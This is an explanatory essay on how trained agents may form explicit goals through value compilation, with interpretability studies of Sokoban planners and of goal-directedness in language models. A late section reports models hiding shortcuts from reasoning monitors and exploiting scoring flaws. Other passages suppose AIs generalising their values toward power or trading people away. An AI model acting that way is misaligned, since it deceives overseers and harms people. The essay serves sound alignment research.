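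The goals the planner finds this way may be quite different from R. For example, heuristics for playing chess refer only to chess, regardless of why training rewarded it, so a planner that studied them would conclude that the agent wants to win at chess.

Children seem to go through something similar. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a child who has picked up the habit of helping sometimes helps when she doesn't want to, and feels uneasy when she fails to help. A rule that people should help makes sense of both, but it might only rationalise her behaviour. *Hints about where values come from* discusses the idea that we interpret our past behaviour as a more powerful agent's flawed attempt to achieve a goal, and then adopt that goal ourselves. On this account, we sometimes create our explicit values instead of discovering them. If AI agents do the same, you could know all of an agent's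 habits and still not know which goals it would get from them.

Language models don't automatically become able to describe the habits they learn. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to write recipes without five banned ingredients. Training raised compliance from 4% to about 90%, but made the models worse at reporting the constraint. Their average reporting score fell from 0.48 out of 5 to 0.16 when they learned from examples and 0.07 when they learned from rewards. Adding examples in which the model described itself didn't restore this ability.

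This fits Ruthenis's view that habits start out unreadable. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent could later read them, because the model was much less capable than the agents Ruthenis has in mind and had little reason to study itself.

### From ambushes to human prosperity

Once an agent has some explicit goals, its planner can treat them as clues, just as it treated the habits. It looks for a broader goal that several of these goals serve, and adopts that one instead. Ruthenis calls this value compilation.

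Suppose the camper has already turned the habit of being on guard at night into the explicit goal of not being ambushed. By reflecting on other habits, the camper has added the goals of escaping from fights they can't win and living where there is plenty of prey. All three goals help keep the camper alive, so the camper concludes that their purpose is to avoid death. In Ruthenis's model, this new goal is about as strong as the three old ones combined. It also gives the camper a reason to take precautions that the old goals didn't, such as boiling water before drinking it.

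The camper can then do this again. Ruthenis imagines an agent combining the goals of avoiding death, making its loved ones happy and gathering resources for its tribe into a general concern for human prosperity.

Each merger changes what the agent is willing to give up. Someone who only wants to avoid ambushes will stay out of the tall grass. Someone who wants to avoid death will run through it to escape a fire, and someone who wants humanity to prosper might run back to rescue other people. The agent still pursues its old goals, but only when they serve the new one.

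*Value Formation* gives the example of a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows. He reflects on this and decides that he really values high status. He would now happily swap his cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. Ruthenis worries that an AI that cares about people could similarly decide that people are just one example of something more abstract, and trade them away.

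An agent may have several reasons to turn its habits into explicit goals. If different habits keep taking control of its planner, it may undo its own work, and Ruthenis thinks others could exploit the agent. Going through a long list of habits before every decision would also be slow. Broad goals are also useful in more situations. For example, someone who knows only the customs of one small culture wouldn't know what to do in an alien civilisation, but someone who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences could at least start finding out what the aliens prefer.

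### Goals that don't merge

Some goals have nothing obvious in common. Ruthenis gives the example of your taste in fruit and your views on the Oxford comma. An agent can keep both such goals and merge them later if it finds a connection.

It's harder when goals conflict. In Ruthenis's model, each goal has a strength that grows as the situation gets further from what the goal requires, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest expected total. Suppose the camper wants to be near water and safe from predators, but the predators drink at the river:

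| Campsite | Strength of safety goal | Strength of water goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| River bank | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Halfway up the hill | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Hilltop | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The camper should sleep halfway up the hill. Both goals are explicit and affect the plan, although neither is part of the other. Ruthenis admits to having no general rule for settling conflicts between goals, partly because some goals can't be half achieved.

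A goal that other goals always override may disappear altogether. If someone's concern for their health is always stronger than their desire to smoke, they will never smoke. But if they came to want cigarettes because they wanted to relax and feel cool, they can break that desire back down into those two goals and look for something harmless that satisfies both. Ruthenis suggests a stylish fidget toy.

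### A child on a tropical island

In *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Alex Turner imagines a boy whose mother raised him to care about working hard. In Turner's terms, the boy has a shard for working hard.

Ruthenis replies by imagining the boy in a new setting. A pandemic has moved his lessons online, and he is staying on a tropical island with his grandmother, who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him. He can hear the sea outside and can put off his recorded lectures indefinitely. A habit of ignoring friends who talk about games during class would not help him there. If he had only his old habits, he might get nothing done until he had slowly learned new ones.

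But if he has the explicit goal of being studious, he can use planning to replace his habits from the first day, without waiting for rewards and punishments to teach him. He can look out for new distractions, predict which ones would stop him working, and make rules such as watching a lecture before he goes to the beach.

Another commenter accepts that the boy can do this, but doesn't see how having an explicit goal frees him from his shards. The commenter thinks shards must have led him to adopt the goal, and shards have to keep it in his mind when the cakes arrive. In this picture, planning happens when an agent's thoughts activate its shards, whose responses become the next thoughts, without a separate planner.

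Ruthenis answers with the example of someone who hates spiders and accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. They don't imagine the night in any detail, so their fear of spiders doesn't put them off, and they wake up with a spider on their nose. If they had the explicit goal of avoiding spiders, they would have checked the plan for spiders first. The commenter points out that they can only learn from such a check that there will be spiders. Something still has to make that a reason to stay at home, most likely the old fear.

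The boy and the spider-hater both show that an explicit goal can do things the habit behind it can't, but not that the goal would survive if the habit disappeared. If the boy stopped caring about work, he might go to the beach even though he still knew exactly how to be studious.

### Who is in control?

Turner raises a similar objection to *Value Formation*, asking why heuristics would lose control to the planner. Turner thinks that heuristics probably directed planning at first, and that more general shards could study the agent's other habits just as well as an independent planner could.

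Ruthenis agrees that planning may have begun this way, and doesn't think heuristics would give up control on their own. Ruthenis argues that training gradually reduces their control, because an agent that generalises from its habits does better in unfamiliar environments than one that only follows them. Turner is wary of arguments about what training would favour. Ruthenis says that this argument is about which small change would help next, not which finished mind would score best.

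The disagreement matters for safety. Turner asks why a shard that values people would support a plan in which people die. Ruthenis replies that the planner acts on its own interpretation of the shard, and that interpretation may have gaps. In a deliberately unrealistic example, an agent cares about people but doesn't mind their thumbs being torn off, and it also has a weaker sadistic streak. The planner might combine the two into a goal that allows tearing off thumbs for fun. This would be less worrying if the shard that values people could still steer the planning, because it could keep the agent from looking for such loopholes.

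Turner's objection to the word "minimise" also applies to treating goals as distances from a target. A liking for ice cream might only affect how you trade ice cream against other things, such as diamonds, without giving you an ideal amount to aim for. Ruthenis concedes that the model doesn't need distances, only heuristics that favour some situations over others.

Even an agent that never wants more than 1,000 ice creams might try to maximise its chance of getting them all, or how long it keeps them. It could instead settle for any plan that is good enough, but Ruthenis thinks a very powerful agent would find extreme plans so easily that its first plan might be extreme.

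When Turner asked what merging would mean for an agent that likes both diamonds and ice cream, Ruthenis said the two wouldn't merge. The agent would decide how to trade one off against the other, then look for the best combination. Ruthenis claims only that agents have an impulse to merge goals as far as they can.

This concession doesn't rule out a wrapper-mind, because a wrapper-mind's final goal can be as complicated as you like. An agent that cared only about diamonds and ice cream, and permanently valued one diamond as much as ten ice creams, would be a wrapper-mind. It wouldn't be one if a bad experience with ice cream could still change that exchange rate.

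### Old values can limit new ones

Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope also expects agents to form new values when they enter unfamiliar situations, but he expects the old values to influence the new ones.

Suppose that you care about being nice and not stealing or killing, and you have to decide which charity to support. Your values don't help much, so you consider classical utilitarianism, which recommends whatever produces the most happiness. This gives you a way to compare charities, but it also applies to stealing and killing, and will sometimes recommend them.

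Pope describes what happens next as a negotiation. You look for situations where utilitarianism clashes with your old values. Each time you find one, you can change the theory, stop applying it to such situations, or reject it entirely. You may end up with a milder version, such as the view that you should follow the rules that generally work out best. Pope thinks any learning system that can have values is likely to do something like this.

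In the story of the vain man, the new value takes over and the old ones survive only as a means to it. In Pope's story, you still care about not killing people, which is why you hold your particular version of utilitarianism. Pope does think that a sufficiently rational agent would act as though it had a single utility function, but that function would be a compromise between its values and wouldn't require one of them to replace the rest.

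### Simple values or familiar ones

The AI researcher Richard Ngo allows for both outcomes in *Value systematization*. Ngo describes how an agent might learn to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Agents have to balance simplicity against conservatism, or keeping the values they already have. People who care much more about simplicity may become utilitarians and accept some uncomfortable conclusions. More conservative people might only extend their concern for those around them to a wider circle.

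Ngo and Ruthenis agree that this process can turn a final goal into an instrumental one. Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty is only a means to an end, and start lying when it's useful. Ngo thinks discussions of shards tend to leave out this possibility. An AI that likes exploring, gaining access to new tools and stockpiling resources might similarly end up wanting power over the world.

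The two accounts differ about what drives the process. In Ruthenis's account, the planner tries to work out what its habits achieve, while in Ngo's, the agent looks for a simpler way to represent what it values. Ngo thinks gradient descent could do some of this simplification without the agent reasoning about it, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions.

They also differ about where it leads. In Ngo's account, values can become narrower as well as broader. An AI that wants resources in general might end up wanting only money if money is the only resource in its later training. Ngo points out that people rarely feel the need to systematise their taste in food, and suspects that AIs will merge their values less than people do. Artificial networks can be bigger than brains and learn from more data, so they may have less need for simplicity.

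Ruthenis had moved away from a nearly identical model by the time Ngo's post appeared in 2023, and now asked why a mind would want to merge its values. If you care about X, Y and Z, discovering that W summarises them simply gives you no reason to care about W instead. You might use W for quick decisions, but you would keep checking that you were still getting X, Y and Z. Ruthenis still thought training could plausibly instil an overriding drive to merge values, but found that story convoluted and unnecessary.

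Ruthenis's new explanation is that agents think about the world at different scales and translate their values from one scale to another. An agent that cares only about Alice and Bob but makes plans for whole countries might try to improve the economy, because that tends to help them. People who think at this scale for long enough may start to care about humanity for its own sake, whereas an ideal agent would never forget that it was doing this for Alice and Bob.

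Ngo accepts that people's values probably drift like this, but thinks there is also a good reason to change them. Familiar values are often too vague to apply. For example, "Don't lie" leaves unclear what counts as lying, or what to do if the truth would break a promise. Broader values can settle such questions, and a capable mind is likely to notice when its thinking doesn't make sense and try to fix it. Ruthenis replies that some values are already clear. If you want a particular gear to turn once a minute, finding out what the rest of the machine does won't change that.

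Ngo's argument seems right about honesty, and Ruthenis's seems right about the gear. Together, they suggest that an agent has a reason to merge values that are vague or often conflict, but less reason to merge two clear values that rarely conflict.

### Does the merging have to finish?

The first part of Ruthenis's model explains how an agent could acquire explicit goals that nobody gave it. This explanation would still hold if the agent stopped merging its goals when a dozen were left. To conclude that the agent ends up with a single goal, Ruthenis has to assume that the merging continues, and *Value Formation* itself describes several things that could stop or redirect it.

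Some heuristics may affect the merging itself. An agent might refuse to consider any argument that it should hate its friends, or decide to stop merging and put up with a few inconsistencies. Ruthenis thinks this is how some people come to follow moral rules without reducing them to a single principle, and sees no reason why AIs couldn't have similar heuristics.

The order of events can also affect which goals an agent forms. Suppose you enjoy looking at spiders, enjoy reading about them, and have an equally strong urge to run away when one is nearby. If you live somewhere with few spiders, you may combine the first two and decide you like spiders. When you move somewhere with lots of them, you might conclude you like them from a distance, or try to suppress your fear. Someone who had met spiders from the beginning might have decided they were neat but too frightening to like. Ruthenis thinks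 an AI whose parameters no longer change might avoid this problem, because it would still have its original heuristics and could merge them again.

There isn't much direct evidence about merging in AI systems. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports that training a language model on one value also changes its tendency to act on others. In the paper, grouping 266 values from real conversations between people and AI helped to predict which values would affect each other in training. So these values aren't independent, but that doesn't mean they are merging. Someone who takes up running might start to care more about both food and sleep without seeing them as the same thing.

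People have made little progress in merging their values, despite having had a long time to do it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes human values as messy, highly dependent on context and apparently irreducible to simple principles such as maximising pleasure. Ruthenis agrees that nobody has finished merging their values, but expects a superintelligent AI to find it easy and to do it if the result would be more effective.

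The commenter who discussed the boy on the island doubts that an agent's values would lead it to try to turn its habits into explicit goals. If you value time with your family, you probably won't start by spending years ranking all possible worlds by how good your family time is in each. An AI that needed a successor it could trust wouldn't have to reduce its values to a formula, because it could make an exact copy of itself.

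## What has been found inside trained agents?

Researchers can look inside a trained agent for plans and goals. Some of the most detailed results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push each box onto a target in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable. It therefore helps to work out a whole route before pushing anything.

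### A network that learned to plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each move to the next. Its training was model-free, so it learned to play Sokoban from rewards alone, without being given a world model or a search procedure such as A*. Agents of this type still do better at Sokoban than the planning program MuZero.

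The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that if the agent planned, these numbers would contain the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Either entry could also be "never".

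Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the answers from the 32 numbers for a single square. Each probe had only 160 adjustable values, so it could hardly have been solving the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones given the picture of the board. When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed paths from boxes to targets, although some plans had gaps.

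The plans also developed over time, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. In one level, the plan first followed an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, the plan changed which box would go to which target. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates, the decoded plans became better predictions of what it later did.

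A probe can find information that an agent doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then changed the agent's memory to represent it as never taking the short route and as taking a first step along the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. With changes of a similar size in random directions, it did so in about 30%. Changes meant to make the agent push a box the long way round worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

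So the decoded plans do steer the agent. But these experiments changed only the route it took, and the boxes still ended up on the targets.

### How the plan spreads across the board

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a network of the same type builds its plans. They didn't need probes, because many of the numbers in the network's memory have simple meanings, such as "a box on this square will go right". They call a set of such numbers, one for each square of the board, a path channel. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are path channels.

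Suppose a box has a target several squares to its right. The "right" channel first becomes active near the box and near the target. The network's weights then copy the activity one square to the right, where the box would land after a push. Other weights extend the path backwards from the target in the same way. These weights contain a small piece of a world model, because they encode how each push changes a box's position. The weights that let a path turn a corner are weaker, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it.

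If a path runs into a wall, the wall produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase it, so another route can develop from the last junction. When Taufeeque and colleagues made these values positive in one level, the network planned a route through the wall. If there are two good routes for the same box, each suppresses the other, and soon only the slightly stronger one remains.

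Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how much the network depends on these plans. At each step, they erased what certain channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the path channels reduced the number of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

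This result fully supports neither side of the argument about whether training produces search. Each part of the process looks like a heuristic, such as "keep going straight" or "turn if you are blocked", and the network never seems to list complete plans and compare them. But together, the heuristics find a route to wherever the targets are, and the network can switch away from a route that fails. Its design probably helps, because the network reuses the same layers for every update and has a memory shaped like the board. A transformer has neither of these features when it makes a single prediction.

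### Bigger boards and longer routes

The network learned on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it a different output stage so that it could play on larger boards. It could solve a zigzag level at up to 15 by 15 squares, but failed on larger versions because the plan faded as it spread. In the path channels on a 40-by-40 board, the plan got no further than 10 to 15 squares.

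They partly fixed this by multiplying the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2. The network could then solve the zigzag level at up to 25 by 25 squares, and another level at 40 by 40. Stronger weights could make the plan get stuck in a loop. In the original failure, the targets were still there and the network still started to plan routes to them, so the goal was not the cause. Someone who watched only the agent's moves might have concluded that it no longer had the goal.

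Training also rewarded the agent for finishing quickly. It received 10 points for solving a level and lost 0.1 for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network represents the length of each route and chooses the shortest. They placed two partly finished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes needed two more squares to reach the target, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one still needed two, it chose the short one.

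The network seems to choose whichever route connects first. Paths grow at a limited speed, so the shortest route usually connects first, but nothing in the path channels represents "short". Taking short routes is therefore an implicit goal of this agent. Getting boxes to targets is a better candidate for an explicit goal, because the network represents where the targets are and its planning starts from them.

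Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. That seems fair if "goal" means the targets on the current board. But the network plans for only one family of goals. It can handle a new layout, or more boxes and targets than it was trained on, but no one can give it the goal of putting every box in a corner, or of leaving the boxes alone and walking to the exit. The only way to change its goal is to move the targets, which falls well short of general-purpose planning.

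Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more networks that they trained separately, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a network with a different design. Some of the network's behaviour is still unexplained, including what determines when it switches from one box to another. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it plans, without giving them the original paper or web access. The team recovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' findings on average, but missed that plans grow from both ends. The paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, so the result is only weak independent support for those findings.

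### Looking for food

In Sokoban, the agent sees the whole board at once and the game has a clear end. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents in ForageWorld, a much more open-ended game. The agent sees only a small part of a 96-by-96 arena and has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half their maximum.

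The agents explored each new arena in widening loops, then returned to places where they had found food. Their choices reflected their experience in that arena, including how many cows they had seen in a place and how often they had met predators there. A probe could estimate an agent's position more accurately than a simple baseline could, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future.

This looks like planning, but it is weaker evidence than the Sokoban results. A probe might predict where an agent will be because the agent has settled on a destination, or just because it tends to keep moving in the same direction. Nobody altered the agent's memory to see whether it would go somewhere else. Decoding position also depended on an extra training task in which the agents predicted their own location. Without it, the probes did no better than chance and the agents did worse in large arenas.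 The task directly trained the agents to represent where they were, whereas the Sokoban networks developed their plans without such training.

### A language model in a maze

Language-model agents take goals in ordinary words, so they can accept a far wider range of goals than a Sokoban network can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested one of them, OpenAI's fairly small GPT-OSS-20B, on a simple task. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square, reasoning in writing before each move.

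The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and six densities of wall, from completely open to a maze in which no path looped back on itself. The agent made ten attempts at each of ten grids for every combination of size and density, or 3,000 attempts in total. The experimenters used the A* search algorithm to find the best moves, and ended any attempt that took more than 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route.

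The agent chose a best move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. It never made a mistake in grids without internal walls, but chose a best move only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. This suggests the agent was responding to the task rather than following a habit such as going up and left.

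The experimenters then looked for a map inside the model. They trained a probe to predict what was in each square from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason. The probe was right about roughly 70% of squares. It often missed walls, but its prediction of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids. A simpler linear probe was much less accurate, scoring 39.1% in 11 by 11 grids, compared with 75.7% for the first probe.

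The prompt stated where the goal was, so it isn't surprising that the model still held some of this information. It matters more whether the model acts on the map decoded from its activity. The experimenters worked out the best moves on each decoded map, and the agent's moves matched them 82.5% of the time across grid sizes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. An agent with a wrong map can pursue its goal competently and still fail, like the one that walked into the glass wall.

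I would be cautious about the last figure because there are only four possible moves, so a wrong move has a reasonable chance of being right on a slightly different map. The agent's moves also generally fitted the real grid a little better than the decoded one, which suggests that the probe was missing something the model used.

Other probes predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that no prediction could inform the next. The most successful type of probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards. But the earlier activity was better for predicting longer sequences. It gave the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards.

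The experimenters suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the next move. It may also matter that the model has by then written down its reasoning and can refer back to it. If so, a probe of only the final activity would miss the part of the plan that is in the text.

Changing the model's internal activity was less successful than in Sokoban. The experimenters replaced some of it with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer had no effect at the points where the probes had worked. The model's choices changed only when the experimenters replaced every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is much like showing it another grid. There is good evidence that the model represents the goal's location,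 but nobody has isolated a representation that can be edited to send the agent somewhere else.

### A key that opens nothing

The same experimenters also added a key and a door to the grid. When the door blocked the way to the goal, getting the key became an instrumental goal. The agent collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Only about 3% of the agent's moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key, so its tendency to go for the key was slight. In a third grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts.

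The experimenters think the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its tendency to go for the key would then be a heuristic, or in shard theory's terms a shard, activated by the presence of a key. The experiment resembles outcome devaluation, since removing the door makes the key useless. The agent passed this test in 83% of attempts by leaving the key alone.

But the agent may have picked up the key in case it proved useful, rather than out of habit. A person playing an unfamiliar game might do the same, especially if the key was on the way. In the grid with two routes, taking the key had no downside. This explanation is less convincing when the agent makes a detour for the key even though the map shows no door, although the model may sometimes have misread the map. The experimenters could have learned more by telling the agent that picking up the key would end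 the game in failure, then checking whether it still went for the key.

### Trying as hard as you can

An agent may fail because it isn't able to do a task or because it isn't trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate these. They define goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use its abilities and resources for a goal it has been given, and measure it like this:

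goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if they aren't good enough to do the task well. One that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure a block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. For an 8-centimetre block, a single measurement is typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 measurements by 0.2 centimetres.

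Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17.5 and the model's real towers 17, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.8.

In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers despite random errors and distracting extracts from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several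 times, and continued without doing so.

Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on the others, and many of the same models were also more willing to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a fairly stable feature of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance only a little. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method would work just as well on a newer one.

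The method depends on the model trying harder at the small tasks than at the large one. If it held back on both, the method would underestimate its ability and give it too high a score. A low score is also hard to interpret. A model might stop measuring because it pursues the goal only weakly, or because it has another goal, such as keeping its answers short. Everitt and colleagues point out that their method measures only how far models pursue the goal in the prompt, not any goals the models already have.

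A high score doesn't show that a goal is explicit, either. An agent with a perfect table of moves for one maze would score high in that maze, because it would make full use of its abilities there. The score measures how completely an agent's behaviour serves a goal, but you need other evidence to know whether the agent represents that goal.

### Two agents that look the same

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that you sometimes can't work out what an agent will do, however long you watch it, even if you know its goal and it is very competent.

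They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to recover. It has learned exactly how each treatment works in its usual patients, 40% of whom have healthy blood pressure. It now has to treat people who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table shows two sets of beliefs that the AI might have:

| | Recovery in usual patients | Recovery with the drug, first set of beliefs | Recovery with the drug, second set of beliefs |
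|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment A** | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Treatment B** | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both sets of beliefs fit everything anyone has observed. They give the same predictions for patients who already had healthy blood pressure, and differ only on how the other patients would respond if theirs became healthy, which the AI has never seen. An AI with the first set would choose treatment B, and one with the second would choose treatment A. Before the drug arrived, the two AIs would have behaved identically.

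In other cases, you can at least rule out some choices. This gets easier if the new situation was common in training, or if you have watched the agent in several environments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that you can't rule out any choices if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how.

You might know even less than this, because the AI might have learned a proxy for recovery. Unless you assume something about how its real goal relates to the one you can measure, its past behaviour doesn't limit what it might do in the new situation. If you assume the two usually go together, you can draw some conclusions, but weaker ones.

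This is consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which assumes that someone can set the agent bets designed to reveal what it believes. Bellot and colleagues' observer only watches the agent pursue one goal, which reveals less about its beliefs.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* draws the stronger conclusion from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal activity. It proposes instead studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The argument has some merit, because a researcher has to decide which goal to look for before measuring anything. You could describe the Sokoban network's goal as solving the puzzle, getting boxes onto targets, or connecting two kinds of coloured square, and the experiments so far don't favour any of these descriptions.

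I think the conclusion goes too far, though. When Bush and colleagues changed the arrows in the network's memory, the agent changed its route, and that result holds whatever the arrows are called. Experiments could also distinguish between some of the rival descriptions of a goal. For example, an experiment could test whether the network still plans a route to a square that is coloured like a target but doesn't count towards solving the level. If two descriptions make the same predictions in every situation you care about, the choice between them may not matter much.

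### When the written reasoning leaves something out

Language models often write down what they are trying to do, but reading their reasoning may not be a reliable way to identify their goals, even if it seems the easiest. The incident with Gemini 1.5 Pro is one small example, in which the model wrote down a sensible intention and then didn't follow it.

Training could create a more serious problem if developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them.

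If a company docked people's pay for admitting in their timesheets that they had cut corners, the timesheets would soon mention far fewer cut corners, but the work might not improve at all. Similarly, someone who read only the model's reasoning couldn't tell whether it had stopped taking shortcuts or just stopped writing about them.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's alignment team (gdmalignment, 2026) says that language models tend to reason in words people can understand because they first learned from human language. The team has also studied when developers can train this reasoning without making it much harder to read. So a model's written reasoning may be fairly good evidence about its aims if nobody has trained the model to make that reasoning look good.

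Written reasoning is probably most reliable when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. According to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report on that model shows that it can often hide things from a system that monitors its reasoning, but does worse on hard tasks when it does so. A model can't easily write about something else while it is working out a route through a maze, but it can much more easily leave out why it chose a convenient shortcut.

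Training can also make reports more honest. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes a method that teaches models to admit in their reasoning when they exploit a flaw in how a task is scored. The method reduced the share of undetected cases from 88% to 6%. This is encouraging, but it also shows how much training can change what a model reports about its own behavior.

Even if a model honestly reports taking a shortcut, the report may not show why the model took it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research says that current models mostly seem to seek reward or the approval of whatever is grading them, without secretly working towards a lasting goal. But Schoen warns, much as cfoster0 did, that a model with a long-term goal could behave exactly the same way.

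### How the findings do on the four tests

No single experiment covers all four tests for an explicit goal, and some of them tested a plan or a map instead of the goal itself:

| Agent | Can someone decode the goal? | Does changing it change behaviour? | Can planning combine it with new facts? | Can the agent report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban networks | Yes, as target squares and routes to them | Yes for routes, but nobody edited the goal itself | Yes, within Sokoban | No |
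| ForageWorld agents | Not tested; probes found positions | Not tested | Probably, as they use what they learn about each arena | No |
| GPT-OSS-20B in grids | Yes, roughly | Only when all layers change together | Yes, as with the key and door | Not tested |
| Models stacking blocks | Not tested | Not tested | Partly; they often neglected useful measurements | Yes, but they didn't always act on it |

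The Sokoban networks come closest to passing the first three tests. In some of Bush and colleagues' example levels, walls appear or disappear and the agent adapts its plan. GPT-OSS-20B can pursue a much wider range of goals, but researchers understand far less about how it does so.

In almost all of these experiments, the agent was given its goal, either as target squares on the board or as an instruction in the prompt. The experiments show that trained agents can represent a goal and plan for it without a built-in planner, but not that they carry goals of their own from one task to the next. GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to keys is the closest thing to an aim that it brought to the task, but the experimenters measured this only in its behaviour. They used probes to look for the agent, the goal, the walls and the open squares, but not the key.

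## What does instrumental rationality require of a planner?

Philosophers use the term "instrumental rationality" to mean taking suitable means to your ends, whatever those ends are. For example, it makes sense to pick up a key if a locked door blocks your way, but usually not if there is no door. An instrumentally rational planner will constantly adopt explicit goals, such as getting the key, but these may reveal very little about its ultimate goals.

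### Taking the means or giving up the end

Suppose you intend to catch an early train, and believe you will catch it only if you decide tonight to set an alarm. If you still intend to catch the train but refuse to set an alarm, your attitudes don't fit together. According to Niko Kolodny and John Brunero in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers largely agree that someone like this violates some requirement, although they disagree about what kind of requirement it is. A simple version of this means-end norm is:

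If a planner intends an end and believes it will achieve that end only if it intends a certain means, instrumental rationality requires it to intend the means or give up the end.

(You could also change your mind about whether the means is necessary.)

The norm applies less often than you might expect. Someone who intends to go to Alaska doesn't have to intend to fly there, because they could go by sea. A dentist who intends to remove a tooth has to intend to use her instruments, but not to cause the pain she knows will result. A new doctoral student doesn't yet have to intend to submit the final paperwork, because that decision can wait.

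The option of giving up the end matters because some means are terrible. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. If the norm required only intending the means, it would seem that the ruler ought to intend murder. But the ruler could also stop trying to stay in power. The norm rules out a combination of attitudes but doesn't determine which of them to change, so the ruler needs some other reason, such as the wrongness of murder, to decide between intending the murder and giving up the end.

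Your attitudes can fit together even when one of your beliefs is false. If you want a gin and tonic and wrongly believe that a bottle of petrol contains gin, mixing the petrol with tonic is coherent, but you still have a strong reason not to drink the mixture. The agent that walked into a glass wall because its map was wrong was coherent in the same way.

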